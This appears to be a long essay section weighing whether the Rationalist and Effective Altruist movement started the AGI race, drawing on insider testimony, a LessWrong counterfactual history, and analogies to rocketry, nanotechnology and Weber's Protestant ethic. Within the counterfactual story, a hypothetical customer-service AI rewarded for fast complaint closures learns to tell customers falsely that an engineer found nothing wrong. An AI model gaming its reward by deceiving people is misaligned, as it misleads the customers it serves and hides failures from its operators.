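The specific parts of the post are still good evidence for the founding claim. Altman had no obvious commercial reason to credit his company's existence to someone who expected it to help kill everyone, and his 2015 blog posts show that he was reading the movement's work at the time. But the post is weaker evidence for the strong claim, because Altman wrote "accelerate", which implies that AGI would otherwise have come later.

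### A physicist's opinion at second hand

Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, reached a similar view before ChatGPT came out. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, described it in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. He said Nielsen thought one of the biggest effects of Effective Altruists' worries about AI was "to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI" and to speed up AI progress overall. Berger raised this as an example of how well-meant warnings can backfire, without saying that Nielsen was right, and complained that the community had not grappled with the possibility.

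The remark is more valuable because it dates from 2021, before ChatGPT's success could have influenced it. It was also awkward for Berger, whose organisation had promised OpenAI $30 million. But he ran Open Philanthropy's work on health and poverty and was explaining why someone might choose that work over longtermism, so an example of longtermists doing harm by accident suited his argument.

Nielsen is well informed, but he didn't work at either company, and Berger relayed his conclusion without his reasons. Berger's version of the conclusion is also too broad. DeepMind's early ties were to the Singularity Institute and the transhumanists, and Effective Altruism was barely organised in 2010. Nielsen may have meant worry about AI in general, in which case he and Altman largely agree. Otherwise he is probably wrong about DeepMind.

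### The argument over the Lightcone offices

Some Rationalists have tried to estimate their own influence. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related causes, and decided to close it in early 2023. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) reproduces their internal messages explaining why. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thought that the Rationalist and Effective Altruist communities and their ideas had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would have felt better about a world in which none of the three existed, though he was quite uncertain about this. He also thought the communities had had a large effect on when AGI would arrive.

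A reader asked how large, and the answers varied enormously.

| Suggested speed-up | How the participant put it |
|---|---|
| Less than 4 years | An argument that a later start would mostly catch up |
| About 5 years | A best guess, from someone "very angry" about it |
| More than 10 years | A probability of perhaps 3% |
| 10 to 40 years | What one participant had assumed other people believed |

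The strong claim is about whether a race would exist today, so it depends on the length of the delay. If the whole history had run five years late, the present would look like December 2021. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would all exist, so there would be a race, although most people wouldn't have heard of it. If it had run ten years late, the present would look like December 2016, with only DeepMind and OpenAI. The strong claim is therefore true only if the delay would have been more than about ten years, and the participant who estimated the probability of that put it at 3%.

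But the participants were discussing when AGI would arrive, and the start of the race could have shifted by a different amount. As the reader who asked the question explained, without the movement people would still have bought graphics chips for video games, and the chips would have kept getting cheaper. More people could have afforded to try training a large model, until one of them got good results and convinced investors. Developers would then have progressed faster than ours did because they started with better hardware. The reader thought that even if the movement had given our world a ten-year head start, the other world would reach AGI less than four years after ours.

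This means that someone can accept the strong claim and still think that the movement had little effect on when AGI arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that our race began in 2015 and leads to AGI in 2030. Without the movement, a race might begin in 2027 and, with better chips, take only seven years. AGI would then arrive in 2034, four years later, but there would be no race today. Anyone who estimates the delay should say whether they mean the delay to the start of the race or to AGI.

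Habryka also worried more specifically about research on training AI from human feedback. In a message reproduced in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, he guessed that this research removed an obstacle to selling AI, and so had "a pretty large counterfactual effect on AI investment". This fits the technical record, which suggests that chatbots would have been clumsier for about a year without the safety researchers. A year's delay in a product that attracts investors could delay much else, but it is much shorter than a decade.

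It is hard to know how far to trust these insiders' estimates. They know the movement well, and some of them know who introduced whom. But the answer depends mostly on what Google or Baidu would have done without DeepMind, and they generally know less about that. One reader accepted that the movement was responsible for Anthropic but wanted more detail about OpenAI, since founders talking at an Effective Altruist conference is far from showing that OpenAI would not exist without Effective Altruism.

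Insiders' interests can bias their estimates in either direction. Guilt about having started the race can make them overestimate their influence, and so can vanity, because it is flattering to have changed history, even for the worse. But people who have given years to a community have a reason to think it did little harm. One participant wouldn't have given up LessWrong's whole history to delay AGI by five years, and was surprised that others thought the effect was that small.

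The participants also influenced each other. One described "a very huge sense of needing to adopt certain views" to get on in the Bay Area. In *What just happened?*, a history of how safety research came to boost AI's capabilities, a member of the same community recalls downvoting a post because they feared the community would alienate OpenAI. People under this kind of pressure are likely to make the same mistakes, so several similar guesses from them aren't much better evidence than one.

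### A quiet alternative history

One LessWrong contributor wrote a year-by-year history of a world without the movement's influence, to answer people who blame Yudkowsky and the Effective Altruists for starting the race. In this world, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman. Hinton and the AI researcher Stuart Russell never become worried. Nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist.

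Deep learning still takes off in 2012, but companies take years longer to buy graphics chips in large numbers. Researchers at Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories do most of the work. They develop the transformer for translation, as Google did in reality, and nobody talks about general intelligence or making models as large as possible.

In 2021, cloud computing companies quietly start selling access to "Language Parroting Systems", language models somewhat better than GPT-2. Businesses use them to negotiate prices and answer customers, and the models hardly grow for the next two years. Hobbyists then find that training the models on much more data makes them far better. The hobbyists can't afford to go further, so the big companies silently take over the idea.

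By 2025 the best models match GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had in 2022, and they begin to cause accidents. One telephone company rewards its automated agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. The company apologises, and its software suppliers add more monitoring screens.

In 2026 companies build models as large as GPT-4 for a few million dollars each, instead of a hundred million or more. In 2027 they spend billions on far more powerful models, which they use internally while outsiders think progress has stalled. By 2028 the quiet world has mostly caught up with the fast timeline of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development accelerates sharply. The delay is about three years at the level of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then shrinks because hardware is cheaper.

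The author expects much weaker safety norms in this world, for practical reasons. Companies sell the models as infrastructure and leave customers to deal with bad outputs. Training from human feedback is expensive, and nobody has argued that it might matter beyond politeness. When models cheat on their targets, engineers fix each case as a bug and don't suspect a general problem. By the time anyone asks what happens if the systems become more capable, businesses and governments already depend on them. The author concludes that removing the movement would have lost a decade of thinking about safety and gained very little time.

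This world has no open AGI race in 2026, so the strong claim is literally true of it. But Google, Microsoft and their Chinese rivals are still spending heavily on models as large as GPT-4, so this outcome would disappoint anyone who hoped that removing the ideologies would stop the technology.

### How good a counterfactual it is

The author admits that the story isn't evidence, but Tetlock and Belkin's criteria can help judge it as an argument. It is clear, because it specifies what changes and gives dates for what follows. But it does badly on their criterion of changing as few facts as possible. Stopping Yudkowsky from meeting three people wouldn't obviously stop Hinton from worrying about AI years later, or Hassabis from wanting to build it, as he had since he was about 17.

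The story also makes a change unrelated to the movement. ASML, a Dutch company, has a monopoly on the most advanced machines for making chips. In the story, European regulators and production problems during the pandemic lead it to license this technology to Intel, Nvidia and others. Chipmakers can then expand production quickly when demand for AI arrives. Without the licensing, the quiet world might take much longer to catch up, so the short delay partly depends on this added event.

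The story may also fail the requirement of cotenability. Companies in the quiet world spend about ten years buying far fewer chips for AI, yet by 2027 they have hardware as good as ours. AI companies have been important customers for advanced chips, and with less of their money, manufacturers might have improved the chips more slowly, even though games and cryptocurrency would have paid for some of the progress.

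Some of the story's details are doubtful. Training sets grow from trillions of words or word fragments to quintillions within months, a millionfold increase and probably more text than people have ever written. It is also hard to believe that nobody inside a big company would think of making models much larger before 2025. Without relying on OpenAI, Baidu's researchers had measured the benefits by 2017, and Shazeer was already talking about trillion-parameter models at Google.

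Readers on LessWrong disagreed about how different the world would have been without Yudkowsky and Bostrom. One thought AI in 2025 would have been only six months to a year behind, with different companies in the lead and less attention to the danger. Philosophy students already discussed thinking machines, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, and Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were predicting when computers would overtake people. On this view, Yudkowsky's introductions only sped up deals that others would soon have made.

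This objection is reasonable against the story but weak against the strong claim, because it removes two people and leaves most of the movement in place. Kurzweil is one of the movement's central figures, and his book influenced Legg. Removing the organised movement and its teachings means removing much of Kurzweil's influence too.

The author replied that people treat technology as if it were predetermined. Solar power was technically available in the 1970s and 1980s, but few people pursued it seriously for a couple of decades. The author also asked whether Microsoft and Facebook, with the goals they had, would have concentrated on language models at all if they had led AI. The solar example shows that companies can leave a workable technology alone for a long time. But language models were already improving translation and search, so Google had a reason to keep working on them even while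 they were poor at everything else.

Another reader suggested that the developers of Replika, an app that offers artificial companions, might have rediscovered large language models. Users would have wanted companions clever enough to help with homework, and if some users had come to harm, politicians would have asked what values the models had. The reader later decided this was implausible because so little had been done about Meta's badly behaved chatbots. It still seems reasonable that developers of companion apps might have rediscovered large language models, since two developers of Google's chatbot Meena left to start their own chatbot company.

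### Getting better estimates

Much of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions, which a careful survey could fix. It would specify exactly what to remove from history, such as the organised movement, its money and the beliefs its institutions spread. Judges would then estimate separately when something like ChatGPT would have come out, when AGI would arrive, and how likely it is that at least two well-funded organisations would be openly pursuing AGI by the end of 2026. Each judge would write down a full range of probabilities, with reasons, before seeing anybody else's.

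The wording has to be precise, because even professional forecasters make mistakes with it. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of AI experts for predictions. In a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, a reader pointed out that the institute had reported some answers as the probability that a scenario would happen. The experts had actually given the probability that it would match reality better than the other scenarios. The institute promised to correct this. It would be easy to make the same mistake with "a delay of about five years", which might be the closest option on a list and still be unlikely.

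Judges should answer independently, since similar people make similar mistakes. If *n* judges are equally reliable and the correlation between the errors of any two of them is ρ, their average is about as good as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.6, which is plausible for people who read the same website and work in the same city, ten judges are worth about 1.6 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten are worth about 3.6. Asking more Rationalists would therefore help much less than asking different kinds of people.

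The judges should come from outside both the movement and its critics. Good candidates are historians of technology, chip engineers, managers who ran research budgets at Google or Baidu, and investors who were funding start-ups in 2010 and had no interest in the Singularity. They would know less about Yudkowsky's friendships, but the organisers could give them the documented facts about how the companies were founded. Most of the uncertainty is about what ordinary companies and investors would have done, which these judges know more about.

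Nobody can check the judges' answers against a world in which the movement never existed. But the organisers could test the judges by also asking them questions whose answers are known or soon will be, such as how long rivals took to match an earlier invention. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A person who gives 70% to something that happens scores 0.3<sup>2</sup>, or 0.09, and lower scores are better. Training improves these scores, but Berger warned in his interview that the gains in the best-known research on forecasting are "not astronomical". Choosing judges with relevant experience and keeping them apart until they have answered would probably help more.

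## Earlier cases: spaceflight, nanotechnology and Protestantism

Scholars have long argued over whether visionary beliefs caused earlier changes or merely accompanied them. Rocketry is probably the closest parallel to AGI, because small groups of enthusiasts wanted to leave the Earth decades before any government did. Nanotechnology is a useful case because its best-known visionary lost control of the field he had made famous. The Protestant Reformation is much more remote, but economists have tested its effects with data on hundreds of places.

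### The rocket enthusiasts

The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge argued in *The Spaceflight Revolution* (1976) that space technology began largely with a social movement. He later wrote in *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited* (2002) that this movement "transcended ordinary commercial, military, or scientific motives". Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in Russia, Robert Goddard in America and Hermann Oberth in Germany first worked out how rockets could reach space. Enthusiasts then formed clubs, starting in Germany in 1927. Wernher von Braun in Germany and Sergei Korolev in the Soviet Union later took the movement on what Bainbridge calls a "military detour", building weapons for governments to get the rockets they wanted for space travel. If Bainbridge is right, armies would probably not have built large rockets when they did without people who wanted to reach space.

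The AGI companies took a similar detour through business. Willy Ley of the German club concluded that it had gone as far as any club could, and that further experiments would be too expensive for anything but "a millionaires' club". OpenAI had millionaire backers, but by 2018 further work had become too expensive for it as well.

The German V-2 missile is good evidence for Bainbridge's argument because it was a poor weapon. The historian Michael Neufeld, in the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), says V-2 strikes killed about 5,000 people, while Allied bombers could eventually kill several times that number in a night. At least 10,000 prisoners died because of the V-2 programme. Each V-2 carried about a ton of explosives and cost ten times as much as the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft that carried a similar load. Weapons and Warfare, a military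 history website, cites an American estimate that producing the two weapons in 1944 and 1945 cost Germany the equivalent of 24,000 fighter planes.

Von Braun's team, meanwhile, was sketching a rocket that could put 60,000 pounds into orbit. In 1944 the Gestapo arrested von Braun, apparently over drunken remarks at a party that Germany would probably lose the war and that the main task was to build a spaceship. This is strong evidence of his motives, but it doesn't show why the army paid him.

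The main reply comes from McDougall, who writes of the rocketeers in *The Heavens and the Earth* that "the state found them". In 1929 the German army assigned an officer, Walter Dornberger, to develop a long-range rocket, and he then visited the club in Berlin and recruited von Braun. Neufeld, in *The Rocket and the Reich*, traces the army's interest to Karl Becker, an artillery specialist who had worked on the gun that shelled Paris in 1918 and thought a surprise weapon could break an enemy's morale. An army can buy a bad weapon because it misjudges the enemy, even if no enthusiast has tricked it.

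Bainbridge answers that such historians concentrate on later phases, and that the movement was crucial at the beginning. The German record only partly supports him. The clubs gave the army a trained engineer and made rockets seem worth trying, and even the officers' enthusiasm came partly from the spaceflight movement. But the army's interest in rockets began with artillery. DeepMind fits Bainbridge's thesis better than the V-2, because Hassabis sought out Thiel, who already took superintelligence seriously, and Thiel provided the company's first large sum of money.

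Bainbridge isn't neutral either. His 2002 essay calls for a second spaceflight movement, which would store people's personalities in computers and eventually send them to the stars, and it cites Kurzweil on merging with machines. He hopes that such movements can change history, and Torres fears that one already has, so both have a reason to overestimate what these movements can do.

### How much sooner the rockets came

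Neufeld thinks the V-2 brought forward the intercontinental missile and the space launcher "by as much as a decade". McDougall thinks it mattered less. He says it contained few theoretical breakthroughs that Soviet engineers didn't already know, and that only "a pure determinist" could regard it as indispensable to the space age. On either view, the atomic bomb gave governments their own reason to build large rockets after 1945, because a missile that could barely hit a city was worth the money if it carried a nuclear warhead instead of a ton of ordinary explosive.

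So the history of rocketry supports a claim about timing. If the enthusiasts brought the whole space race forward by ten years, then without them there would have been no space race in 1960, but there would have been one by 1970.

That ten-year figure is a doubtful measure of the movement's influence, because Neufeld was estimating the effect of the V-2. He points out that America and the Soviet Union already had rocket groups before they captured any Germans, but enthusiasts had started some of those groups too. Michaud (1986) recounts in *Reaching for the High Frontier* that a few students and enthusiasts began testing rockets at the California Institute of Technology in 1936, and that their project grew into the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Removing the whole movement might therefore have caused a longer delay than removing the V-2.

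We can't treat the national movements as entirely separate experiments. Siddiqi (2004) notes that historians have traditionally described the Russian, German and American movements as parallel but independent. Bainbridge agrees that the pioneers began without influencing one another directly, but says their publications then created an international network. So the idea of reaching space by rocket is a fair example of multiple discovery, but we can't count each club that followed as a fully independent case.

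Spaceflight resembles AI least in what made the technology worth funding. The atomic bomb, which suddenly made missiles far more valuable, came from physicists and governments with no particular interest in space travel. In AI, much of the evidence that persuaded later investors came from OpenAI, which the futurist movement had helped to create. Google's search engine and translation service gave it independent reasons to develop language models, but neither increased the models' value as suddenly as the bomb increased that of missiles.

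### Cosmists, popular science and Sputnik

The Soviet case shows how easily an ideology's influence can be overstated. According to a popular story, the Soviet space programme grew out of Russian cosmism, a mystical tradition that shares its name with the modern cosmism in Torres and Gebru's acronym. Russian cosmism's supposed founder, Nikolai Fedorov, taught that humanity's common task was to resurrect everyone who had ever died. People would travel through space to collect the scattered particles of the dead, then settle the resurrected on other worlds.

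The Fordham University historian Asif Siddiqi looked for evidence that this philosophy reached the people who built the rockets and found none (Siddiqi 2016, *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*). Fedorov's disciples printed 480 copies of the first volume of his work and didn't sell them. Tsiolkovsky is said to have learned about space travel from Fedorov in a Moscow library in the 1870s, but in his handwritten notes he says only that he "noticed" Fedorov there. In a published version, this became "met". Tsiolkovsky credited Jules Verne with giving him the idea of using rockets to explore space.

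Tsiolkovsky wrote a lot of mystical philosophy, including a theory that atoms are alive and happy, and proposed eliminating "imperfect" people. Korolev and the other engineers admired his mathematics, but Siddiqi found no sign that they had read the philosophy. Soviet censorship can't easily explain the lack of evidence. Hundreds of memoirs of the space programme came out in the 1990s, many of them harshly critical of the Soviet state, and none contains any hint of a mystical motive. Writers only began assembling "Russian Cosmism" into a single tradition in the 1970s, more than a decade after Sputnik.

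In the abstract of an earlier article, *Imagining the Cosmos* (2008), Siddiqi traces the Russian movement for space exploration to both technological utopianism and cosmism. This is compatible with his later position if cosmism contributed to the popular excitement of the 1920s but didn't motivate the engineers who later built the rockets.

In process tracing terms, cosmism fails a hoop test, because an idea can't have motivated people it never reached. The case for a futurist influence on AGI is much stronger, because futurist ideas did reach founders of DeepMind and OpenAI before they started those companies. But each of the seven ideologies has to be tested separately, and the companies' founding records contain no comparable evidence of modern cosmism. A resemblance between Goertzel's manifesto and something an executive said fifteen years later isn't enough to show influence.

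A more ordinary enthusiasm did reach the Soviet engineers. Korolev read and corresponded with Yakov Perelman, who wrote popular books about space travel. Valentin Glushko, who designed the engines for the first manned flight, said that one of those books had set him on the right path. In Fordham University's profile of him, Siddiqi explains that amateur rocket clubs asked the Soviet government for money, got none, and then came back saying that their rockets could carry weapons. This contradicts McDougall, who thinks that the Soviet state, like the German one, found its rocketeers, and it is good evidence for Bainbridge's military detour.

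Korolev used the same approach to get a satellite launched. By the 1950s he was running the programme to build a missile that could reach America, and the government had little interest in space. He collected American newspaper articles about plans for a satellite and used them to persuade Nikita Khrushchev to let him have a couple of rockets. Even after Sputnik reached orbit in October 1957, Khrushchev showed little enthusiasm until he saw the Western headlines.

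Sputnik therefore had two separable causes. The Soviet state wanted the missile and would have built it without any interest in space, but the satellite it carried was an enthusiast's side project. Siddiqi's *The Red Rockets' Glare* explains Sputnik as the result of both state policy and popular enthusiasm. Siddiqi concludes that "You need both the science and the utopianism".

Scientific curiosity and military rivalry would very probably have led to a satellite within a few years even without Korolev's enthusiasm. American scientists had proposed launching one during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, and von Braun's team put one into orbit 17 weeks after Sputnik. Without the spaceflight movement, the delay would have been longer than 17 weeks, because von Braun was an enthusiast too and Sputnik had given Washington a reason to hurry.

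Google and Microsoft had commercial reasons to build large language models, just as the Soviet state had military reasons to build missiles. The open attempt to build AGI, a machine that could do nearly all human intellectual work, looks more like the satellite, which people with a larger vision added to a technology others already wanted. The comparison is imperfect because a satellite and a warhead are different objects, whereas a language model built to answer customers' emails may be a step towards AGI whatever its owner intends.

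The enthusiasts soon lost control of the space race. They had expected a reusable rocket plane first, then a space station, a Moon base and an expedition to Mars. President Kennedy decided in 1961 to go to the Moon because he wanted a contest with the Soviet Union that America could win, not because enthusiasts had lobbied for it. NASA then chose a method that reached the Moon quickly but left no station behind. In 2002 Bainbridge complained that nobody had gone beyond low-Earth orbit for thirty years. The movement had helped to make the race possible, but it couldn't make governments keep paying for it once they had what they wanted.

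### Nanotechnology without its visionary

The historian Patrick McCray describes a similar loss of control in *The Visioneers* (2013). He uses "visioneer", a blend of "visionary" and "engineer", for someone who imagines a future transformed by technology, does some of the technical work, and promotes the result to the public and to politicians. One of his main examples is Eric Drexler, who worked on designs for space colonies in the 1970s.

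Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build almost anything by putting atoms in the right places. Some could copy themselves. They might cure diseases and make goods almost free, but runaway copying might also destroy life on Earth. People have made similarly extreme predictions, both good and bad, about AGI. There were also personal links between the two fields. Marvin Minsky wrote the book's foreword and supervised Drexler's doctorate, and Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute, whose conference Gubrud later attended with his paper on artificial general intelligence.

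McCray shows how Drexler helped win attention for nanotechnology, including in Congress, where he testified in 1992. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative and proposed to raise federal spending on the field from about $270 million a year to nearly $500 million. But most of the money went to chemistry, new materials, electronics and medicine, and hardly any went to assemblers.

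The scientists who took over had good reasons to distance themselves from Drexler. Many thought assemblers were impossible, and talk of self-copying machines frightened the public. Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist and a leading advocate of the initiative, argued in 2001 that a molecular machine's "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his machines needed no such fingers, because they could position reactive molecules much as enzymes do. Smalley won at least the political argument. The nanotechnology law that Congress passed in 2003 ordered a study of molecular self-assembly, a standard subject in chemistry, instead of the study of molecular manufacturing that Drexler's supporters wanted.

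Yet Smalley wrote in 2003 that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his interest in nanotechnology. His account is good evidence that Drexler's vision recruited at least one important scientist who rejected most of it. Altman similarly credited an opponent, Yudkowsky, with influencing him.

It is much weaker evidence that the field needed Drexler. In 1981, five years before his book, two physicists at IBM built a microscope that could image single atoms. Smalley and his colleagues discovered a new form of carbon in 1985. The government was spending $270 million a year on such research before Clinton's announcement, and chipmakers had to understand very small structures anyway. Without Drexler, scientists would probably have done much the same work, perhaps with less money and under several names.

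Nanotechnology shows that a vision can attract money to a field without determining how scientists spend it. AGI has only partly followed this pattern. The futurist movement no longer controls the speed of the race, as Amodei found when two governments rejected his proposal for a slowdown. But the movement's goal has survived and spread to companies such as Meta and Alibaba.

One reason for the difference is who controlled the money. Established scientists and government agencies ran the nanotechnology programme, so they could leave assemblers out. The people who wanted AGI ran their own companies. They could also show investors language models that kept improving, whereas Drexler had designs and calculations but no working assembler. If language models had stopped improving in 2020, the software industry built on them might still have succeeded, but its early talk of "AGI" might now seem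 slightly embarrassing.

### Testing Max Weber

The sociologist Max Weber made the most famous claim that a belief caused an economic change. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–1905), he argued that Protestantism, especially Calvinism, encouraged people to treat work as a calling and to save their profits instead of spending them. He thought these habits helped to create modern capitalism.

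Protestant parts of Germany were richer than Catholic ones in Weber's day, but that alone doesn't show that religion was the cause, because places that were already prosperous or well educated might have been quicker to become Protestant. To address this, Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann used distance from Wittenberg, where Martin Luther began the Reformation, in *Was Weber Wrong?* (2009). Luther's ideas spread outwards from there, so counties nearer Wittenberg tended to become more Protestant. Economists call such a variable an instrument. It works if it changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Becker and Woessmann had to assume that being near Wittenberg, a small and unimportant town, didn't make a county richer for some other reason.

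They studied 452 Prussian counties in the 1870s and 1880s. In a simple comparison, literacy was roughly ten percentage points higher in a wholly Protestant county than in a wholly Catholic one. Using distance from Wittenberg, they estimated a difference of nearly twenty points. Protestant counties also had higher incomes and more people working outside agriculture.

Luther wanted Christians to read the Bible for themselves, so Protestant towns built schools. Becker and Woessmann asked how much of the Protestant economic advantage literacy could explain. As a hypothetical example, if a Protestant county were 10% richer and 20 points more literate than a Catholic one, and each extra point of literacy raised income by 0.4%, literacy would account for 8 of the 10 percentage points, leaving 2 for a work ethic or anything else. Using plausible estimates of how much literacy raises income, they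 found that literacy could explain most of the real gap.

Davide Cantoni reached a different result in *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation* (2015). He followed the populations of 272 cities in the German lands from 1300 to 1900, using city growth to measure economic growth because good income figures don't exist for most of that period. Local rulers usually decided a city's religion, so it was less likely to depend on the inhabitants' business habits. If Protestantism helped the economy, Protestant cities should have started to grow faster than Catholic ones after the Reformation. Cantoni found no such effect, and using distance from Wittenberg as an instrument didn't change the result.

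The two studies can both be right, since a city can become richer without growing, and literacy may have raised incomes mainly when industry needed educated workers in the nineteenth century. But Felix Kersting, Iris Wohnsiedler and Nikolaus Wolf challenged the Prussian result in 2020. They found that incomes, savings and literacy in late nineteenth-century Prussia differed between Germans and Poles, not between Protestants and Catholics. They attribute the differences to discrimination against Poles, most of whom were Catholic. Economists can therefore mistake the effect of one factor for that of another even with data from hundreds of counties and an instrumental variable.

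### What the Weber studies can teach about AGI

Becker and Woessmann's result suggests that a belief can have its effect through a by-product. Protestantism may have made people richer by teaching them to read, and Catholic schools could have taught them to read just as well. Similarly, the futurist movement may have mattered mostly because it introduced founders to investors. If so, a conference with the same guests and no interest in the posthuman future could have had a similar effect. The AGI case differs in that many of the real guests came because of the doctrine.

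Cantoni compared Protestant cities with Catholic ones, so he could detect only effects that differed between them. If Protestants had invented a better way of doing business and Catholics had quickly copied it, both groups would have grown equally fast, and he would have found no effect, even though Protestantism had raised growth in both. This is Galton's problem again, and a comparison of today's AI companies would have the same problem.

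Weber himself thought that capitalism no longer needed religious support once it was established, because competition forced everyone to behave the same way whatever they believed. This describes well how Microsoft and Google have behaved since ChatGPT was released.

The most important difference is that Cantoni had 272 cities to compare, while there has been only one AGI race. Researchers could do a Weber-style study of something smaller, such as whether students at universities with an early Effective Altruist or Rationalist group were more likely to join AGI companies. They would need a factor unrelated to AI that explained why some universities had such groups. That would be hard to find because many of the groups began near Stanford, Berkeley and Oxford. Even a perfect study would show only whether the movement recruited people, not whether a race would have begun without them.

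Adding a few historical analogies helps less than we might hope. Suppose we picked three visionary movements at random and found that each was clearly unnecessary. If such movements were necessary in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup>, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 63%. The result would therefore still be compatible with visionary movements being necessary more than half the time. With 100 such cases, the upper limit on *p* would fall to about 3%.

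Spaceflight, nanotechnology and Protestantism aren't a random sample. Scholars tend to study movements that seem to have achieved something, and most visionary movements achieve very little. Spaceflight enthusiasts are among the better-documented failures. By the mid-1980s, about 48 American groups were promoting space, with some 300,000 members and more than $30 million a year between them. Michaud found that they had played no significant part in most major decisions about space since 1972. Their one clear victory was the defeat of a treaty on the use of the Moon, and they had more powerful allies in that effort. Enthusiasm on that scale wasn't sufficient to get a space colony built, but we can't infer from this whether a much smaller group was necessary to start the AGI race.
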